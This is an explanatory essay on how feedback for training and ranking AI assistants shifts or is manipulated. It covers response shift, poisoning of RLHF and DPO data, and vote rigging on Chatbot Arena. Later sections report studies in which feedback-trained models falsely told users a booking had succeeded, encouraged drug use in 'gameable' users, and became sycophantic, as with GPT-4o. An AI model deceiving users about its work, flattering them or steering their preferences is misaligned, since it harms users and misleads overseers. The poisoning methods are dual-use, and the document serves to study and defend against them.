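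Medical researchers call these effects response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After the worse pain of a kidney stone, the patient rates the same back pain at 3. Besides recalibration and redefinition, medical researchers recognise reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of a concept counts. After a serious accident, for instance, friendships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability.

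Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found response shift in 16% of all the effects tested. This is better evidence of how common response shift is than the share of studies that detected it, 87%, because the studies tested an average of 32 possible effects each. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5% level, about 81% of studies would find at least one effect by chance alone. Typical recalibrations were modest, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but a developer watching for small changes in ratings could easily mistake one for a decline in quality.

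### Putting old and new scores on one scale

One remedy is retrospective re-rating, known as the then-test. Suppose users gave an assistant an average of 4.0 in January and 3.6 in July. In July the developer also asked them to rate the January assistant again, and the average was 3.5. By their July standard, the assistant had improved by 0.1, but the change in their standard, called recalibration, lowered ratings by 0.5 and hid the improvement.

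The method assumes that people remember January accurately and apply the same standard to both July ratings. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists other reasons why the January scores might differ, including a wish to please and beliefs about change. For example, people who expect improvement may remember the past as worse than it was. A developer can help users remember by showing them the actual January answers. But if someone now gives an old answer a lower score, their taste may have changed rather than their use of the scale, so the developer should also ask which of two old answers they prefer.

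Anchoring vignettes do not rely on respondents' memory. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people on the same scale, and the researcher looks at where they place themselves among those people. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, partly because self-reports can be so misleading. For example, the state of Kerala had India's highest life expectancy but also, by far, its highest rate of self-reported illness.

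For an assistant, the vignettes could be three saved answers of clearly different quality. If a user rates them 2, 3 and 5 and rates today's answer 4, today's answer falls between the middle and best saved answers. If a year later the same user rates the saved answers 1, 2 and 4 and a new answer 3, the new answer falls in the same place, so the lower score is recalibration.

King and colleagues state two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found violations of both among older adults in eight African and Asian countries. Saved answers about current events also get worse as they age, so questions with stable answers make better anchors.

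Vignette ratings can also be very noisy. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked 100 patients to rate 16 vignettes and 93 of them to do so again three to six months later. Agreement between a person's two ratings of the same vignette was poor for nine vignettes and fair for the other seven, with no score above 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings moved in no consistent direction. Correcting each user's scores with such ratings would add a lot of noise, but an average over thousands of users could still reveal a shared change.

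Tests of measurement invariance use several related questions instead of extra material. They model each rating as

rating on question i = interceptᵢ + loadingᵢ × overall opinion + error

and check whether the intercepts and loadings stay the same over time. Suppose users rate accuracy, clarity and length. If people with the same overall opinion now give lower marks for length, its intercept has dropped, which suggests recalibration. If the length rating has become more closely tied to overall opinion, its loading has risen, which suggests that length matters more to them.

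The test works only if most questions are free of response shift. If users become stricter about everything at once, the model will wrongly show a fall in their opinion. A change in one intercept can also have a cause other than response shift. Sébille and colleagues point out that patients might rate their acute pain lower because they have adapted to it or because they have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain. Likewise, the marks for length may drop because the answers got longer.

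The choice of method can affect the conclusion. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, applied three methods to 110 students' ratings of a course before and after an exam. The then-test and the invariance tests gave reasonably similar results, but a method based on "ideal" ratings gave rather different ones.

### New annotators, instructions and forms

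Some of these changes are easier to measure because developers cause them. Before replacing annotators, a developer can have the old and new groups judge the same saved comparisons. If the old group chooses the detailed answer 70% of the time and the new group 60%, a ten-point drop after the switch is not evidence that anyone's preferences have changed.

The same approach works for revised instructions if the developer randomly assigns the old and new versions for a while. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring how often an annotator gives the same judgment under different framings and when the order of the two answers is reversed. Low consistency across framings suggests that people construct a preference on the spot, so new wording could change the results a great deal, while low consistency across orders suggests that they aren't reading carefully.

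A new form can also change how closely raters agree. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people rated a chatbot's answers more consistently when the form gave them a reference value as an anchor. Closer agreement doesn't mean the ratings are more accurate, since an anchor can pull everyone towards the same wrong number.

Operators of public sites have little control over who votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes LMArena's predecessor, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users in the first nine months, an average of fewer than three each. Voting surged whenever the site added models or updated its rankings, and people who come for a launch may differ from regular voters. A modest number of careless voters could also affect the rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) replaced 10%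 of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models it tracked moved five places in the ranking.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The best evidence that users' standards rise also comes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, and they could pick a winner, call a tie or say both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

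Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many short, overlapping comparisons. But fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters could explain the rise:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
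|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompt | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods when the voting page's code did not change | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

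The same voters became harsher, so a changing mix of voters can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere. Voters who saw a strong model in one comparison were not harsher in the next, which suggests that they adjusted slowly rather than reacting to a momentary contrast.

Choices between answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Recalibration would produce this pattern, although a steady overall share could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

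Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters demanded more or noticed more flaws. They did not have the text of the prompts, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the difficulty labels did not capture. They also identified voters by network address, which can count everyone in an office as one voter.

The unchanged models can serve as anchors, much like vignettes. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19. This method doesn't require anyone to vote twice, so a developer could use it by mixing answers from an old, frozen version of the assistant into the live comparisons.

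The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally, including a real increase in what users need. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores, one measured against a fixed standard and one against users' current standard.

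## Deliberate manipulation of feedback

Chatbot Arena's voters became stricter without anyone organising it. In other cases, a person or group deliberately tries to change the feedback, and the developer has to decide whether the new votes are any evidence of what users want.

### False votes and changed minds

Suppose 700 of 1,000 users vote for an assistant's detailed answer over its brief one. A group that wants the assistant to be brief can lower the detailed answer's share from 70% to 55% by adding 273 fake votes for the brief answer. It could also argue in advertisements that long answers waste people's time. If this persuades 150 of the 700 users to change their minds, the share also falls to 55%.

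Only the fake votes are feedback manipulation. They misrepresent what users want, and a developer who follows them makes the assistant worse for most people. The votes cast after the advertisements accurately reflect what users want. A new preference that lasts is a genuine change even if misleading advertisements caused it, though the developer may still have reasons not to follow it.

Several cases fall between these two:

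| Who votes | Does the vote match the voter's own view? | What the feedback misstates |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | No real voter | The number of voters and their views |
| Real users whom someone pays to vote a certain way | Not necessarily | The views of those who vote against their own judgment |
| Real users who mark down good answers to protest against a price rise | No | Their view of the answers |
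| Real users who organise and vote as they feel | Yes | How common their view is |
| Users whom an advertising campaign has persuaded | Yes | Nothing |

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, use "adversarial drift" in a different sense, for attackers who change their own behaviour to get past a classifier, as when spammers reword their messages. A spam filter should learn from the reworded messages because they really are spam, whereas an assistant should not learn from planted votes.

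### Scattered false votes and false concepts

Poisoning means adding false examples to the data a system learns from. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) proposes a taxonomy of poisoning for data streams. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts scattered single examples, while in a concept-based attack, the false examples together form a consistent pattern that looks like a real change.

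Scattered false examples mainly distort how the assistant responds to a real change. Suppose users' preference for detail really falls from 70% to 55%, and attackers reverse one vote in ten at random throughout. The recorded share falls from 66% to 54%, so a 15-point fall looks like 12 points, and the assistant adapts too little. If the attackers instead wait for the real fall and then reverse one in ten of the votes for the detailed answer, the recorded share drops to 49.5%. The assistant then overreacts, because a slight majority seems to prefer short answers when 55% of users still prefer detailed ones.

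A false concept can do more. In a stable period, the 273 votes for the short answer cause a false alarm and an unnecessary update. During the real fall, attackers could hide the change by adding 500 votes for the detailed answer to every 1,000 honest votes, which keeps its share at 70%. They could also misdirect the update by voting for answers with some other feature, such as praise for a product. Outlier filters may catch scattered false votes, but Korycki and Krawczyk argue that they miss a false concept because its examples resemble one another. An attacker needs to know the real data well to construct a false concept.

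They also designed a detector to resist both kinds of attack. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data and uses it to reconstruct each new example. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 examples and tracks its trend. It raises an alarm when the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next. Two additions protect the network from poisoning. One limits how far an extreme example can change the network, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

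Korycki and Krawczyk tested their detector on 12 streams of one million to nearly ten million examples, none of them about preferences. They reversed 5 to 25% of the labels or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, then measured how well a classifier performed when each detector triggered its retraining. Classifiers using their detector performed best on all 12 streams under both attacks. With enough false concepts, classifiers using the five standard detectors did worse than random guessing.

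These attacks were easier to resist than attacks by a determined group would be. The experimenters picked random labels to reverse, so the false labels were much like ordinary mistakes. Each false concept had only 250 examples, so even 100 false concepts made up at most 2.5% of a stream. The design also assumes that attacks are small and come and go, while real changes grow and persist. A group that keeps voting for months breaks this assumption, and a new preference that starts among a few users could look like an attack.

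### What ratings can teach a language model

In the examples so far, false votes compete with honest votes on the same question. An attacker can have more influence on a subject that hardly anyone else asks about. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers with only ordinary user access. These attackers can choose what to ask and rate the model's replies, but they can't write the replies or edit the training data. If the developer later trains the model on their ratings, the effects reach everyone who uses it.

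The main experiments trained Zephyr, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, with a method that learns from individual ratings of good or bad. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary preference dataset. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%.

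False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. At this scale the model reverted to what it had learned before, and even when half of 10,000 examples were false, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claim. Bad habits were easier to plant than facts. With 200 false examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, had a much weaker effect for the invented animal, at 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. These numbers hardly support Hillel and colleagues' description of the effects as comparable.

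The success of an attack depended mainly on the number of false examples, not their share of the data. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback didn't cancel the false feedback because it covered other topics. False ratings that make up 1% of the total barely move the overall average, so a drift detector that tracks the average would probably miss them. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge also changed very little.

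All of this feedback was simulated, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. The experiments show that the training methods can be vulnerable, but not that anyone could manipulate a particular assistant this way.

### How many labels an attacker must reverse

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give a theory of attackers who can reverse existing comparisons but can't add new ones. During training, each comparison pushes the model's parameters in some direction. In a simplified type of model, called log-linear, reversing the comparison between answers a and a′ changes that push by a fixed amount:

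β × (features of a − features of a′)

The features are numbers that describe an answer, such as its length, and β is the penalty strength from the DPO formula. The change is the same at every stage of training. To make the developer train a particular model, the attacker needs a set of reversals whose changes add up to a specific total, G.

This gives a condition under which an attack is impossible. Let B be the largest change that any one reversal can cause, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar changes line up, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same or opposite directions. No set of K reversals can reach the target exactly if

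(size of G)² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1))

Suppose G is ten times as large as B. The formula then rules out attacks with fewer than 10 reversals if μ is 1, fewer than 28 if μ is 0.1, and fewer than 100 if μ is 0. The guarantee weakens as μ rises because reversed votes that are all about length can reinforce one another, while reversed votes about unrelated things mostly can't. A large dataset is likely to contain at least two nearly identical comparisons, which puts μ close to 1 and leaves only the weakest guarantee. An attack that the formula doesn't rule out may still be impossible.

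In the test on real data, Yang and colleagues reversed 7 of 50 human comparisons, then checked whether the attack algorithms could identify them from the resulting target. Both algorithms found all seven. Because the target was built from those reversals, a solution was certain to exist. The test shows that the search works, but not how often an attacker could reach a goal of their own choosing, or whether the attack would work on a full language model.

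Yang and colleagues cite earlier theory which found that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. The result that 100 false examples work among 10,000 others does not contradict this, because the attackers' goals differ. The theory concerns an attacker who wants to impose a whole chosen policy, so all the honest data count against the attack. When an attacker plants a single claim, only feedback on the same subject counts against it.

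### Vote rigging on comparison sites

Model-comparison sites are a natural target because a high ranking is good publicity. Two studies from January 2025 added false votes to about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, without altering the live site. Since the models are anonymous, someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models.

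| Goal in the simulation | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the fifth-ranked model up to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Move the fifth-ranked model up to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Move the 129th-ranked model up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attack takes many more conversations than votes because the site picks models at random and the attacker votes only when the target appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also change the target's rank by voting on other models, because the site fits all the models' Bradley-Terry scores together. With 20,000 false votes, an attacker who used every comparison raised a model by about ten places, while one who rigged only the target's own comparisons raised it by about four.

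At the time, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempts to rig its ranking, and it already had some protection against bots. The first study estimates the price of an attack as

number of accounts × price of an account + number of actions × price of an action + cost of learning to recognise the model

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions are almost free, so the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the last item. With a limit of 100 actions per account, an attacker who needs 206,000 conversations would need 2,060 accounts. If the site also ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one for each conversation at about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 in all. But this wouldn't stop an attacker who can recognise the model from any answer, for example by a hidden watermark.

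### Defences and what they assume

Limiting each account's influence works if accounts are hard to get. If the 273 false votes come from ten accounts and the developer counts one vote per account, only ten false votes remain and the detailed answer's share is 69.3%. If the attacker has 273 accounts, all 273 false votes still count. Requiring people to log in makes accounts harder to get, but it may also change who votes or how they behave.

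Another defence is to flag accounts with unusual votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates how probable an account's votes would be if they came from a typical user, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated typical users have votes that improbable. This catches attackers who vote at random when their target isn't involved, but misses those who follow the public ranking instead. The site could add small random errors to the published ranking to expose accounts that copy it, but this would also make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

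Min and colleagues found that when one of their attacks cast about a fifth of its votes normally, detection by this kind of check fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The check also assumes that honest users have similar tastes, so a user with unusual preferences, or one whose preferences changed before everyone else's, may look like an attacker.

Filtering individual votes has the same problem in a worse form. Min and colleagues tried discarding a vote whenever the losing model's chance of winning, based on past results, was above a set limit. At the strictest limit, 70%, their best attacks still gained six or seven places. Suppose a developer uses this filter on the assistant's feedback with a limit of 65%. The detailed answer used to win 70% of the time, so the filter discards every vote for the short answer. The detailed answer then gets 100% of the remaining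 votes, both before and after users change their minds.

Developers can compare the open vote with a panel of trusted raters, which attackers can't easily infiltrate. The developer recruits, say, 500 people, verifies their identities, and shows them the same pairs of answers that other users judge. If each person judges one pair, chance typically moves the panel's result by about two points. So if the panel still prefers one type of answer 70% of the time while the open vote for it falls to 55%, that is strong evidence that the open voters differ from the panel. Some may be fake, or the mix of users may have changed. If the panel also falls to 55%, fake accounts probably aren't the cause, but a persuasion campaign could have influenced both groups.

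The panel is useful only if attackers can't join it and its members resemble the users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that restricting evaluation to known people gives more control but makes the results less representative of real use. It cites earlier research in which paid crowdworkers rated generated text very differently than school teachers did.

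### Training that limits the damage

A developer who can't identify the false votes can still train in a way that limits their harm. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build a defence on the same theory as their attack. They give each comparison a score equal to the size of the change that reversing it would cause. Reversing a comparison doesn't change its score, so the developer can compute the scores from the poisoned data. The developer then assumes a limit K on the number of reversals and removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

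Whichever comparisons the attacker has reversed, the remaining effect on the average push in training is at most

K × (highest remaining score) / (N − K)

where N is the original number of comparisons. The developer pays for this limit by losing honest data.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of the 160,000 comparisons, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference.

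| Attack | No trimming | Soft trimming | Full trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the highest-scoring comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Aims at a chosen target model | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

In the second row, all three methods had an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. Trimming worked very well when the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons it removes, but it reduced the divergence by only 9% against an attacker with a specific goal. When attackers reversed fewer labels, losing honest data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if the developer sets K too low, and the theory covers only log-linear models.

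Trimming could also slow the response to a genuine change in preferences. If length is one of the features, a comparison between a very long answer and a very short one gets a high score. Trimming would remove many of these comparisons first, although they are the clearest evidence of what users think about length.

### Whether to resist or follow the same fall

The limit K is a corruption budget, an assumed maximum amount of false data. Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme introduced a budget of this kind for bandit problems in 2018, limiting the total amount by which an adversary can alter the rewards. The learner tries to ignore the alterations and find the option that is best under the true rewards. With a variation budget, which limits how much the true rewards change, the learner instead tries to follow every change that matters.

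The same fall from 70% to 55% counts differently toward the two budgets. If the votes are false, each round at 55% adds 0.15 to the corruption, because the recorded share is 15 points from the true one. If preferences have changed, the fall adds 0.15 to the variation once, and staying at 55% adds nothing.

| Pattern in the votes | Corruption, if the votes are false | Variation, if preferences changed |
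|---|---|---|
| Falls for 100 rounds, then recovers | 15 | 0.30 |
| Falls and stays down for 1,000 rounds | 150 | 0.15 |
| Falls and stays down for 10,000 rounds | 1,500 | 0.15 |

Faking a fall therefore takes more corruption the longer it lasts, while a real fall needs none. A developer who is sure that no attacker could cause more than 150 units of corruption can conclude after 1,000 rounds that at least some of the fall is real. But the developer has to base that limit on knowledge about attackers, such as the price of accounts, because the votes are the same in either case. A developer who allows for 1,500 units would resist a real change for 10,000 rounds, and one who allows for too little would eventually mistake a patient attacker's faked fall for a real one.

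### When real users organise openly

Suppose an association for people with reading difficulties publicly asks its members to vote for shorter answers, and 273 of them do. Each uses one account and really does prefer short answers. Adding their votes to the 1,000 earlier ones lowers the detailed answer's share to 55%. A coordination check would probably flag these members because they all vote the same way within a few days, but limits on accounts wouldn't affect them.

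On one reading, this is manipulation. The association is deliberately shifting the feedback towards what its members want, and the result misrepresents users as a whole. Most people would get shorter answers than they like because they didn't know about the campaign. If the developer gives in, other groups will learn to organise too, and the assistant will follow whichever group gets the most people to vote.

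On the other reading, the organised voting is legitimate participation. The voters are real people who are honest about their preferences and aren't hiding anything. Feedback buttons never gave a representative sample, because most users ignore them. Discarding the members' votes would favour people who happen to click buttons over people who took the trouble to organise. It could also silence the group that long answers affect most.

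Both readings can be partly right, because the votes are good evidence of what the members want but not of how many users agree with them. The developer can weight the members' votes to match their share of users, without treating any vote as false. If people with reading difficulties make up 5% of users and everyone else still chooses the detailed answer 70% of the time, the share among all users is 66.5%, not 55%. Whether the members should count for more than 5% because they have more at stake is a normative question.

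The developer should also check what the campaign asked people to do. If it told members to reject every long answer, even ones they found useful, some votes are false, even though the voters are real and the campaign is public. It would help if the developer showed a random sample of members some pairs of answers outside the campaign and asked them to explain their choices.

A group that wants shorter answers could get them through a personal setting, without changing the assistant for anyone else. A personal setting wouldn't satisfy a group that wants the assistant to stop explaining some subject to anyone. That group's votes may be just as sincere, but they express a wish about what other people should see. A developer who treats them as ordinary ratings would mistake that wish for a judgment of the answers.

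## How an assistant changes the preferences it learns from

An assistant can change the feedback it receives even when nobody runs a campaign or plants votes. People who use it every day get used to its style, adopt its claims and come to rely on it, which affects how they rate its later answers. A developer who trains on those ratings may unintentionally reinforce the outputs that influenced them.

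### A model in which actions change the person

Engineers usually describe a system that makes repeated choices as a Markov decision process. The process consists of the possible states s of the world, the actions a that the system can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R that stays the same throughout. The system's task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

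The dynamic-reward decision process of Carroll and colleagues adds the preference state θ. Its transition probabilities are

T(next s, next θ | current s, current θ, a)

so a single action can change both the world and the person. Each preference state also has its own reward function. For an assistant, s could be the conversation so far and a the next reply, and today's reply can affect how the user will rate tomorrow's.

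The total reward now depends on which version of the person does the rating. Under the simplest of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare, the person rates each step as they are at that moment:

total reward = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

A recommender system that learns from clicks as they arrive effectively uses this rule.

In their main example, Bob has two possible preference states. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and Bob the believer rates it at +100. If doing nothing to ordinary Bob is worth 0, the totals are:

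| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

From the third step on, influencing Bob earns more than leaving him alone. Even if each step of doing nothing were worth 10, influencing him would still earn more, 100 to 30. Ordinary Bob's objection counts only once, because Bob no longer holds it after the first step. Yet at the start he would have asked the system never to show him such material, even if he later became a believer.

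This can happen without the system aiming to convert Bob, as long as one policy turns out to get more reward than another during training. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for influence exists whenever every best policy makes the person's preferences evolve differently from how they would have naturally, even if the change is a side effect.

An assistant can change a person's preferences without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot cook soup together, and the person grows to like whichever task they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves delivering onions can enjoy each soup more than someone who loves delivering plates. A robot that maximises the person's reward may therefore block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions.

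### How far ahead the system plans

One possible remedy is to shorten the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose reward the system counts. With a horizon of one step, the system counts only the immediate loss of 100 in reward from showing Bob conspiracy theories. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon, including good influence such as teaching someone a difficult subject, which takes many steps and may annoy them at first.

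A long horizon makes slow influence possible and gives its benefits time to outweigh the reward lost at first. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple class of cases with two preference states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, influence is the best policy for any sufficiently long horizon. The initial loss only affects how long the horizon must be. If the first step lost 10,000 in reward instead of 100, influencing Bob would yield more total reward from step 102 instead of step 3.

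But short horizons also create bad incentives. A misleading headline gets more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned with the site, so they click less later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose the misleading headline, while one with a longer horizon can account for the later loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Even with a longer horizon, the incentive returns at the last step of a fixed-length plan. In their version of the example, the best plan offers real news until the final step and then switches to clickbait, because the loss comes after the plan ends.

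Changing the horizon therefore replaces some incentives with others. The real horizon may also be longer than the one in the training code. A developer who trains on single replies but releases only the versions that people use more over several weeks is selecting for effects that take weeks to appear.

### Changed preferences, flattery and steering

Suppose an update makes an assistant warmer, and its share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 60% to 70%. The assistant could have caused the rise in at least three ways.

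Users may have come to like warmth. If so, θ has changed, and they would now also give higher ratings to warm answers that the developer saved last year.

Ratings may also rise when users' preferences have not changed, because the new answers contain more praise, which people have always tended to reward. These users would give the saved answers the same ratings as last year. False statements can raise ratings in the same way, because a user who wrongly believes that the assistant has completed a task will approve of its work without having changed their standards.

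Finally, users may have noticed that the assistant learns from ratings and started to steer it. Someone who wants more warmth could give a thumbs-up to every warm reply, including useless ones. The rating is then an instruction to the assistant rather than a report of how much the user liked the answer. If the developer pools such ratings to train the assistant for everyone, this steering becomes a form of feedback manipulation.

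If ordinary Bob knew how the system added up his ratings, he could steer it by rating conspiracy theories at minus a million to prevent his own conversion. Bob the believer could then rate them at plus two million. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end, so the developer could learn very little from the size of a rating.

There is less evidence about steering by real users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggest that a user of an assistant with a memory could train it, intentionally or not, into harmful behaviour that it shows only to that user. They didn't test this. Their experiments instead examine whether training on ratings teaches a model to win approval by harmful means.

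### Training on users whose feedback can be gamed

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated users, who talked with it in conversations of only one or two exchanges and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on those ratings over repeated rounds.

In one task, a user asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed. The user couldn't see the error, and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like task, users wanted approval for behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar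 problems.

Not every user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy task with a mixed population. Most users preferred sound advice, but a minority were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by the users' background descriptions, which implied, for example, that a user was gullible. The result also held when the descriptions contained no such hints.

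A developer who monitors average ratings could easily miss this. If 2% of users go from approving of half their replies to approving of all of them, the overall approval rate rises by only one percentage point. A CUSUM test tuned to detect a rise from 70% to 71%, with false alarms at least 10,000 ratings apart on average, would need about 38,000 ratings to detect the change. The developer would then probably take the alarm as good news. The model trained with 2% gameable users also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

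The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

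Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they had designed to reward harmful answers. The experiments therefore show that training can find this weakness if it exists, but not how many people have it. They are also mainly evidence about flattery and deception rather than preference change, since the simulated users usually rated replies by a fixed standard. The closest case to a changed preference involved simulated users who asked whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, but Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

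### What OpenAI and Meta found with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more sycophantic toward real users, though no controlled experiment isolated the cause. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

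A modest change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer beat an honest one. Suppose the main signal puts the honest answer 2 points ahead, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If those ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 0.5 points. If the weight rises to 0.8, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 points.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable trial, and its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when the trial results look good.

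In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users enjoy at first and later tire of. By Carroll and colleagues' argument, it could also reward an assistant more for gradually changing users so that they become easier to satisfy. There is little reason to think that GPT-4o had already changed users in this way. The update was in general use for only a few days, so users probably liked being flattered before it came out.

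Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what goes wrong with user ratings. It describes 15 versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

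Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, waiting instead for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to favour those too. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the predictor could do well by using the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. All of these errors can occur without any change in users' preferences.

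Nie and colleagues used the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation only to rank candidate replies, so that the model could train on the best. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, but training on that reward could go wrong too. For version 12, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning of overfitting.

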